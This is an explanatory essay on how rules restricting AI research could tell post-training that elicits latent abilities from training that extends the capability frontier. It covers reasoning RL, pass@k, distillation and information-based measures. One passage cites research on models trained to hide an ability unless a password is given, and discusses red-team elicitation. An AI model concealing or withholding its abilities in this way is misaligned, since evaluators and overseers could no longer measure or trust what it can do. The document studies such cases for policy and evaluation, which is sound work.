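# Eliciting latent abilities versus extending the capability frontier in rules that restrict AI research

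## Post-training and why research rules must classify it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in several rounds. The first and longest round, pre-training, produces a general predictor of text. Post-training is any later training that changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Since about 2024, a growing share of developers' progress has come from post-training, especially in mathematics and programming.

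Some proposals to halt or slow the most advanced AI would limit both computing power and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft of such an agreement. Research restrictions ban or control the development of AI methods, and whoever drafts one has to say which work advances AI capabilities. Post-training is hard to classify because some of it may only make a model do more reliably what it could already do, which is elicitation, while some may make the model able to do what it could not do before, which is extension. The two can look the same from outside because in both cases a familiar procedure may lead to a higher test score.

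### From text predictor to reasoning model

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underneath its reasoning system (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A language model that has had no training beyond this stage is called a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of worked mathematics, but its basic skill is continuing a text, and it answers questions unreliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) reports that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples. The same models still produced correct solutions to hard problems when given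 enough attempts.

The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, it takes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1. Pre-training used to account for nearly all of a model's training FLOP. In a 2025 essay with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, put pre-training's share at 90 to 99 percent for the period when the EU was drafting its AI Act. For one openly documented 32-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days on the base stages and about 9 on post-training, after which the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on fewer chips.

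Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in post-training. The developer puts together prompts and the responses it wants, and trains the model to reproduce those responses. The arithmetic resembles that of pre-training, but the texts are far fewer and more carefully chosen. Afterwards the model answers questions, keeps to a format, and shows its working if the examples did. The quality of the examples limits what the model learns. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions often leave out the steps where a solver checks or reconsiders, so a model that imitates them does not pick up those habits.

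In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a problem and scores whatever it produces, instead of supplying an example answer to imitate. In reasoning RL, the score comes from an automatic check of the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits mathematics problems with a known final answer and programs that pass or fail their tests.

### One step of reasoning RL

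DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example because Guo and colleagues trained it directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. One step of its training ran as follows.

1. The training program drew 32 questions. For each one the current model wrote 16 separate answers, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the answers differed. That made 512 answers.
2. A checker compared each final answer with the reference and gave it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A second reward, for laying out the response in the required format, is left aside here.) Nothing in the check looked at whether the reasoning was sound.
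3. The program scored each answer against the other answers to the same question. If *r* is an answer's reward, its score, which the literature calls the advantage, is *A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. The program adjusted the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage became more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. One term in the formula capped the size of the change, and another penalised drift away from a reference copy of the model.

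If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is nearly +4, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

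The training run had 10,400 such steps, for a total of more than five million sampled answers. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses also grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking.

The procedure can only strengthen answers that the model has already produced, but it may still add new abilities because every update changes parameters that the model also uses on other questions. A model that fails a problem 16 times early in training may succeed on it a few thousand steps later. How much this happens in practice is disputed. Yue and colleagues, for instance, find that the reasoning RL of their day mostly made models quicker to reach solutions already within the base model's range.

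### Distillation and mid-training

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The student may learn from the teacher's finished text or, to imitate it more closely, from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model into several smaller models. Distillation can take far less compute than training the teacher did. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

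Distillation is hard to regulate by counting FLOP because the student's abilities depend on three amounts of computation: its own training, the teacher's training, and generating the teacher's outputs. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's training. Distillation is also the kind of post-training that is least plausible to describe, in general, as eliciting what the model could already do, since the teacher can supply something the student never had.

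Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training, and its boundaries are vague. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning, that uses a mixture of general text and more specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparing models for post-training as one purpose of mid-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits the stage with systematic gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

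Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pre-training total, and the team deliberately included instructions and samples of step-by-step reasoning. The stated aim was a base model from which thinking and tool use could be "easily elicited" later. This matters to a drafter because when post-training seems only to bring out an ability, the same developer may have added that ability shortly before, with that post-training in mind.

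The terms are also used inconsistently. Ettinger and colleagues use "base model" for the model after mid-training, whereas a strict definition would stop at the end of pre-training. Read literally, "any training after pre-training" would count mid-training as part of post-training, but the Olmo team places it before post-training. The stage doesn't determine the method either, since *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) moves reinforcement learning into the middle stage. A rule that restricted post-training by name but not mid-training would encourage developers to do the same work a stage earlier.

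### Why a cap on computation is not enough

A model's abilities depend on both the size of its training run and the methods used in it. The simplest rule for halting AI progress would restrict only size, by forbidding runs above a certain limit. Large runs need thousands of expensive chips, which are physical objects that inspectors could look for. But Scher and colleagues argue that under such a rule, abilities can keep rising through better methods.

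How fast capabilities would rise is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years into an agreement would match a run that used 27 times as much computation at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a yearly factor of two to six, or 8 to 216 over three years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, collects estimates from 3 to 60 a year. Averages may also mislead because progress is uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed 7.2-fold on its own.

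*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two ways of looking at this progress, and each corresponds to a different weakness in a compute cap. With computation held fixed, capability rises, as it would in monitored data centres running just below the limit. The computation needed for a given capability also falls, so a dangerous model eventually fits on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. An agreement could lower its limits every year, which would work for a while, but Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months.

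There is a serious reason to think these figures overstate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain may be a by-product of growing computation, because some of the most important innovations help mainly at large scale. It extrapolates that two such innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If that is right, a cap on computation would itself slow the gains from better methods, and the historical rate would be a poor guide to the rate under an agreement.

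But that evidence comes from pre-training. Post-training can greatly improve an existing model with little computation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes is much the same model after reasoning training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the additional training probably used less than a tenth of the computation of the original pre-training. Epoch AI judges that spending the same computation on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI has not published the computation figures and o1 also spends longer on each question. Even so, it is hard to see how a limit on total FLOP would restrict a gain of this kind. Scher and colleagues list future methods that make "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" among the major risks to their agreement,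 partly because there might be little warning.

The same proposal calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and aims to keep the restriction as narrow as possible. To be narrow, the rule must define what it forbids.

### A base model whose score doubles

Suppose an agreement of this sort is in force. A laboratory takes a base model whose pre-training ended before the agreement began and applies a publicly available reasoning RL recipe unchanged. The total computation stays far below every limit, and the model's score on a mathematics test doubles. Has the laboratory advanced AI capabilities?

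In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on about 1,200 practice problems using a standard reinforcement learning recipe. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent.

A drafter could reasonably answer yes. Someone who asks the model a question once now gets a correct answer about twice as often, and a model is useful or dangerous because of what people can get out of it. The whole case for restricting research was that better use of the same computation would undo the cap, and here a modest amount of extra training has produced a large gain. The gain would also spread beyond one laboratory, because permitting this training would mean permitting it on every other base model left over from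 before the agreement.

The case for answering no starts with another result from Wang and colleagues, who got the same 73.6 percent when they trained the model repeatedly on a single problem. Training only on a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail, also brought a large gain. The base model could already do nearly all of that problem, and its answers varied mainly at the last step, a cube root. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from the full set of problems, though not all of it, to the model's learning to present its answers in the proper format. A single problem can hardly have taught the model the rest of competition mathematics, so it presumably already had most of the ability the test measured. The laboratory also discovered nothing, since the recipe was public. Nor did it improve on the best AI system in the world, since DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3 percent on a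 500-problem version of the same test.

The two drafters may agree on all of these figures but mean different things by "capabilities advancing": an advance in this model, in the stock of known methods, or in the best system in existence. They may also be making different guesses about how many of the remaining problems the base model would have solved with a hundred attempts. The 36 percent score measures only how often it was right on its first attempt at each problem.

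## Defining elicitation and extension precisely enough for a rule

With unlimited attempts, the base model would solve all of the remaining problems too. Each time a language model writes a token, the softmax, the operation that turns the network's output into probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every text that fits in a response, including a correct solution, has some chance of appearing. Even picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 200-token proof about once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and set it aside as infeasible.

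A drafter who defined extension as making the impossible possible would therefore restrict nothing. Common sampling settings do give some texts zero probability. Yue and colleagues, for example, discard the least likely tokens at each step, roughly the last 5 percent of the probability, so many texts cannot appear. But anyone who runs the model can turn that setting off. So the claim that a model could already do something is meaningful only relative to a limit on effort.

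### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can in practice produce under finite sampling, search and training budgets. Post-training is elicitation if it only raises the probability of behaviours already in that set, and extension, which they call capability creation, if it adds new ones. The set depends on the base model, the sampling settings, the check that recognises a success and the compute available. They do not claim that there is one correct way to measure it.

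A behaviour here has to be a class of texts, such as all correct solutions to a problem, because any single long text is improbable. A model that gave each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.8 would produce that exact answer about once in 10⁴⁸ attempts, though it might solve the problem in different words in half of its attempts.

If the budget for elicitation includes training, any ability that a permitted training run reaches counts as latent, and nothing is left to count as extension. A workable definition has to hold the model's parameters fixed and limit the budget to attempts, perhaps with some search.

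### How reward reweights what a model already does

Li and Liu use a standard formula to explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains without leaving the accessible support. Many reinforcement learning methods trade reward against drift from the base model. For a single prompt, the goal is to find the distribution *q* over responses that maximises

(average of *R*(*y*) under *q*) − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀)

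Here *y* is a response, *p*₀(*y*) is the base model's probability of writing it, *q*(*y*) is the probability after training, and *R*(*y*) is the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from *p*₀. It is the average of ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) under *q*. The number β sets the price of moving. At the best *q*, the derivative with respect to each *q*(*y*) is zero:

*R*(*y*) − β · [ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + 1] − λ = 0

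where λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for *q*(*y*) gives

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is again whatever constant makes the total 1. Before that rescaling, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward and on β.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. A base model that is right once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴) would be right about 69 percent of the time after training, while one that is right once in 100 million attempts (10⁻⁸) would reach only about 0.02 percent. On a test with one attempt per problem, both base models would almost certainly fail, so the difference would show only after training.

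The cut-off depends on β. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, and even the one-in-100-million answer rises to a probability of 83 percent. In practice, sampling sets a tighter limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run generated about five million answers. Among these, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁴ would appear more than 500 times, while one with probability 10⁻⁸ would most likely never appear, in which case the reward could not strengthen it.

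The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on one question can improve performance on another. That effect could raise the success rate on a hard problem from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ partway through a run. The formula shows that a large gain is compatible with elicitation, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular gain came from elicitation.

### Four regimes of post-training

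Li and Liu sort post-training into four regimes according to whether and how the base model can produce the target behaviour before training. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent. Much format and style training is of this kind. In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare on a first attempt but appears under repeated sampling, like the 10⁻⁴ answer above. Training in this regime can raise scores so sharply that people think it has created a new ability. Evaluators can check for this mistake by testing whether the base model succeeds when given more attempts.

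Barrier-crossing discovery concerns behaviours that require a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. A complete attempt would succeed once in ten billion tries, but a search program that could check each step and keep the correct ones would need only about 100 attempts at individual steps. Li and Liu argue that crossing such a barrier requires changing how the system generates its attempts, for instance by adding search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. The last regime, which they call unsupported, covers behaviours to which the base model gives zero probability. The formula fails there because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the model needs new information from another source.

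These boundaries are less firm than they look. Li and Liu say that strict possibility is too weak a test because the softmax gives nearly everything some probability, yet they define the unsupported regime by a probability of exactly zero. A drafter would have to read that zero as "no success within any feasible number of attempts". The line between tails and barriers also depends on how many attempts are feasible, since someone who could make ten billion would find the ten-step solution in the tail.

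The regimes do help show why a rule should not classify training by the name of the method. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own rare successes is tail reweighting, but fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add something the base model could not reach. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty on drift mostly amplifies existing behaviour, but it may cross a barrier when combined with search or tools.

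### Counting attempts with pass@k

The simplest budget is a number of attempts, *k*. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure, which comes from earlier work, to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short Python programs.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Nobody knows *p*, though, and putting an estimate of it into this expression gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and average the following over all problems:

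pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If a model gets 2 of 200 samples right and *k* is 100, the fraction is (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 0.25, and the estimate is 75 percent. The naive expression with *p* = 0.01 gives only 63 percent. This matters for a rule because underestimating the base model makes elicitation look like extension.

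According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires each sample to be an independent draw for the same prompt, and *n* to be reasonably large relative to *k*. A search program that uses one attempt to plan the next violates the independence condition, so a budget that allows search needs another unit, such as total computation.

Suppose a test has only two problems, and the base model solves each 1 percent of the time. After reasoning RL, the model solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other.

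| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 10% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 92% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 69 attempts. Ordinary assumptions are enough to produce such a crossing. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case with three problems, in which one set of answers is right 53 percent of the time on the first attempt and another only 13 percent. By 20 attempts, the second set is ahead, 84 percent to 67 percent.

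On the problem that the trained model now solves, training was elicitation under a budget of 256 attempts, because the base model already had a 92 percent chance of solving it. Under a budget of ten, the base model had only about a 10 percent chance, and the same training looks like extension. On the other problem, the model lost an ability. A model that gained one new problem and lost two would also show a fall in average pass@256, so a tester has to compare the models problem by problem to find out whether training extended anything.

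A definition that uses "within 256 attempts" must also specify the required chance of success. If that is at least 50 percent, the dividing line is a first-attempt success rate of about 0.27 percent. With 1,024 attempts, it is about 0.07 percent. Yue and colleagues regard 128 and 1,024 attempts as realistic budgets, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested a further-trained version of Codex on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7 percent with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the researchers used the problems' own tests to choose a sample, and 44.5 percent when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. An intruder can see whether an exploit works and so gets something like the higher figure, but someone who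 wants a sound research plan has no such check.

When answers are short, a large budget also makes it easier to succeed by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the correct answer about 63 percent of the time. The best sampling settings can also depend on the number of attempts. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how random the samples are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A budget that gives only a number of attempts therefore leaves out much that affects the result.

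### How little it takes to unlock an ability

Other definitions measure how much a developer has to add to the model, rather than how many times someone has to prompt it. The idea became prominent in 2023, when Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 selected prompts and responses for their paper *LIMA*. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that this evidence came mainly from chatbot-style tasks, where the necessary changes are mostly cosmetic, and that it was unclear how models improve at reasoning.

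Another possible measure is the number of parameters that training has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. That is a tiny share of a model with billions of parameters, and it seems unlikely that so small a change could contain a whole new skill.

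*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures prompts, training examples and parameter changes on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when given access to the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. Reaching 78.4 percent took roughly 150 kilobytes.

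Despite its apparent exactness, this definition has three weaknesses. First, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled point at which adaptation stops being superficial, and they decline to choose one. Second, no procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so their figures are upper bounds. A tester could show that a little information was enough, but could never show that a lot was necessary, which is what proving extension would require. Third, they measure only the finished program, not the effort of finding it. A laboratory might use an enormous amount of computation to find a one-kilobyte patch, and a rule about research would presumably need to account for that.

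Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead count the information a model absorbs during training. They warn that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical beforehand. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *L*]

where ℓ is how badly the model, with the parameters θᵢ₋₁ it had just before training example *i*, predicts the answer *y*ᵢ to the question *x*ᵢ. *L* is the final model's average error on fresh examples. Both are in bits. If the answers in the training data are random, the sum is about zero, because nothing the model memorises carries over. Where an ability is latent, the amount absorbed per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. Where the model has to learn it from scratch, the amount may rise for a while, since the model has to see several components before it can generalise.

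*Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the same measure, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, sometimes only a single example. Donoway and colleagues describe an intervention that supports a causal reading. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance cut the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100, and turned a teaching task into an elicitation task. By this measure, an ability that a developer had added in mid-training would also count as elicited. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reasoning RL, which is the case drafters most need to classify.

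Counting the information needed and counting the attempts needed can classify the same training in opposite ways. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, such a model might fail thousands of attempts, so training that made the ability available would look like extension. The same training is clearly elicitation if we count information, because one short string is enough to produce the ability. The reverse can also happen, since a base model might solve a problem once in 200 attempts but still need a great deal of data to solve it reliably.

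### What outsiders could already obtain

A rule could also treat an ability as already present if a specified group, with specified resources and access, could get it out of the model. This would borrow an idea from Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which argues that, for a model whose deployment stays fixed, the adequacy of a red team's elicitation depends on whether the team is more capable than the adversaries it stands in for.

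This ties the definition to actual danger and handles the password case well, because the rule can specify what outsiders know. But the answer depends on their access. Someone who holds the parameters can fine-tune the model, while someone with a chat window can only write prompts. If a laboratory has never released a model, outsiders can obtain nothing from it, so the rule would have to specify some hypothetical access. The answer can also change over time. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have elicited latent abilities from models, sometimes long after release. The same training could therefore count as extension in the month of release and as elicitation a year later, even though the model had not changed.

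### Three meanings of "frontier"

"Capability frontier" can mean what one model can do within a budget, what one model can do reliably, or what the best existing AI system can do. The two-problem example gives a different result under each meaning. Suppose throughout that another laboratory has a model that solves both problems 95 percent of the time.

| Meaning of "frontier" | Before training | After training | Result |
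|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reach (pass@256) | 92% | 50% | Retreats |
| The model's reliable performance (pass@1) | 1% | 45% | Advances |
| The best system in existence (pass@1) | 95% | 95% | Unchanged |

Real models can behave this way. Yue and colleagues found that on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on first attempts but about 9 points lower when each had 128 attempts per problem.

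The meanings can also appear together in one paper. Yue and colleagues credit reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 with advancing the frontier of language models, but also argue that reasoning RL has not widened the range of problems that the models they tested can solve. Both claims could be true, since making an existing ability reliable may be enough to produce the best system in the world.

The definition of "best system" needs its own limit on the number of attempts. Without the other laboratory's model, training would raise the world's best first-attempt score from 1 to 45 percent, but the world's best score within 256 attempts would stay at 92 percent, as long as someone had kept a copy of the base model.

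## Evidence that reasoning RL mostly reshapes sampling

If extension means success within a stated number of attempts, anyone with the versions of a model from before and after RL can test for it by giving both the same problems and the same large number of attempts, then checking whether the earlier version catches up. Yue and colleagues did this for a range of models and tasks. The earlier version usually caught up, which is the main evidence that reasoning RL elicits latent abilities more than it extends the capability frontier.

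### The base model catches up

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 base model with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that an open project had already trained by reinforcement learning. Most of these versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which rewards only correct answers. The six tests ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For programming and for mathematics with diagrams, open projects usually start from a model that has already had some fine-tuning, so they used that model for comparison instead of a true base model.

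Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings, and each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Each version had 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on AIME and another small competition set.

The trained models did better on first attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The base model's 9-point lead on Minerva, mentioned earlier, is one example. Two models trained for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, showed the same pattern, even though one started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model. The curves for programming and diagram problems were similar.

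A problem-by-problem comparison gives much the same result. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved. The trained model's success on that problem might be due to extended capability or to chance.

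A trained model's answers are also less varied, which could put it at a disadvantage when it has many attempts. Yue and colleagues checked this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's results improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, the group-scoring method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They used 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH for training and 821 others from the same collection for testing.

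| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a rough ceiling and compare each algorithm's first-attempt success rate with it. In the table, the six algorithms fall 41 to 45 points short. So even if reasoning RL can only elicit latent abilities, the algorithms they tried achieved less than half of the improvement that elicitation could provide.

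The same figures give less support to the paper's other claim, that reasoning RL narrows what a model can solve. At 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms matched the base model or scored slightly above it. On MATH500, which was not in the training data, all six scored slightly above it (96.4 to 97.4 percent, against 96.2). These results are closer to a tie than to a loss. A clear loss appeared only when GRPO ran for longer, while the first-attempt score kept rising. A drafter can rely more safely on the finding that these runs added little within 256 attempts than on the finding that they reduced what the model could solve.

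### A few decisive tokens

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model. For this they use perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model:

PPL(*y*) = exp( −(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) )

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the answer, and *T* is the answer's length. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. They collected 16 answers per problem from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and computed each answer's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model was already likely to write answers like them.

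The perplexity test covered only two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, which can hide a few crucial ones that the base model is unlikely to choose. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 995 of them a probability of 0.9 and five crucial ones a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 1.15, close to the 1.11 it would be if every token had a probability of 0.9. But the base model would make all five crucial choices only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

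Differences between base and trained models seem to be concentrated in a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its first-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and raised the score to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain.

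Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent of the gain by itself, so much of the gain did not depend on deep mathematics. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model pauses to check its work, cut the score to 4.5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was 14.7 percent.

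This experiment can be read as evidence of either elicitation or new capability. The base model wrote 96 percent of the tokens in each successful answer, which looks like elicitation. But on a single attempt it could not supply the other 4 percent, and those tokens changed all the text that followed. Performance over many attempts is better evidence than the share of tokens. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter pair, the base model solved 68.3 percent and the trained model 66.8 percent. The trained models' lead disappeared even though these models are a newer generation than those in the 2025 comparison.

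### Distillation widened coverage

The same test gives a different result for distillation. Yue and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, one with ordinary instruction training, one with reinforcement learning, and one that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The distilled version scored well above the base model at every number of attempts they tried.

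Their explanation is that in reasoning RL the model learns only from its own attempts, and attempts that stray far from what it learned in pre-training are usually nonsense and earn no reward. A model trained on a teacher's examples does not have that limit. The comparison included only one distilled model, but both models started from the same parameters, so the contrast is hard to attribute to differences between base models.

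There is some evidence of the same contrast inside the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) identified which attention heads contributed to answers on reasoning problems before and after training. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on written-out solutions brought many new heads into use, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed in use. Under GRPO, only a few new heads appeared at a time, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways.

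Their check on whether the new heads matter is less convincing. Switching off the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a drop of one problem out of 30, and its AIME 2025 score by three problems. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching them off raised the 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. Counting new heads is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the model can do.

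The comparison of curves gives rule drafters a reason to treat reasoning RL and distillation separately, even when both use the same base model and produce similar first-attempt scores.

### Do lucky answers explain the result?

In mathematics, pass@k is scored only on the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this overstates the base model's ability, because with hundreds of attempts the model will often reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In one example, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a curve, the base model wrongly claimed that the rhombus had to be a square, made a second mistake, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

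Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It is calculated like pass@k, except that a sample counts as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the judge. It checked each solution three times, and they reported separate results for requiring at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B on five tests.

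On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the stronger evidence because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23 because the base model also soon found sound solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

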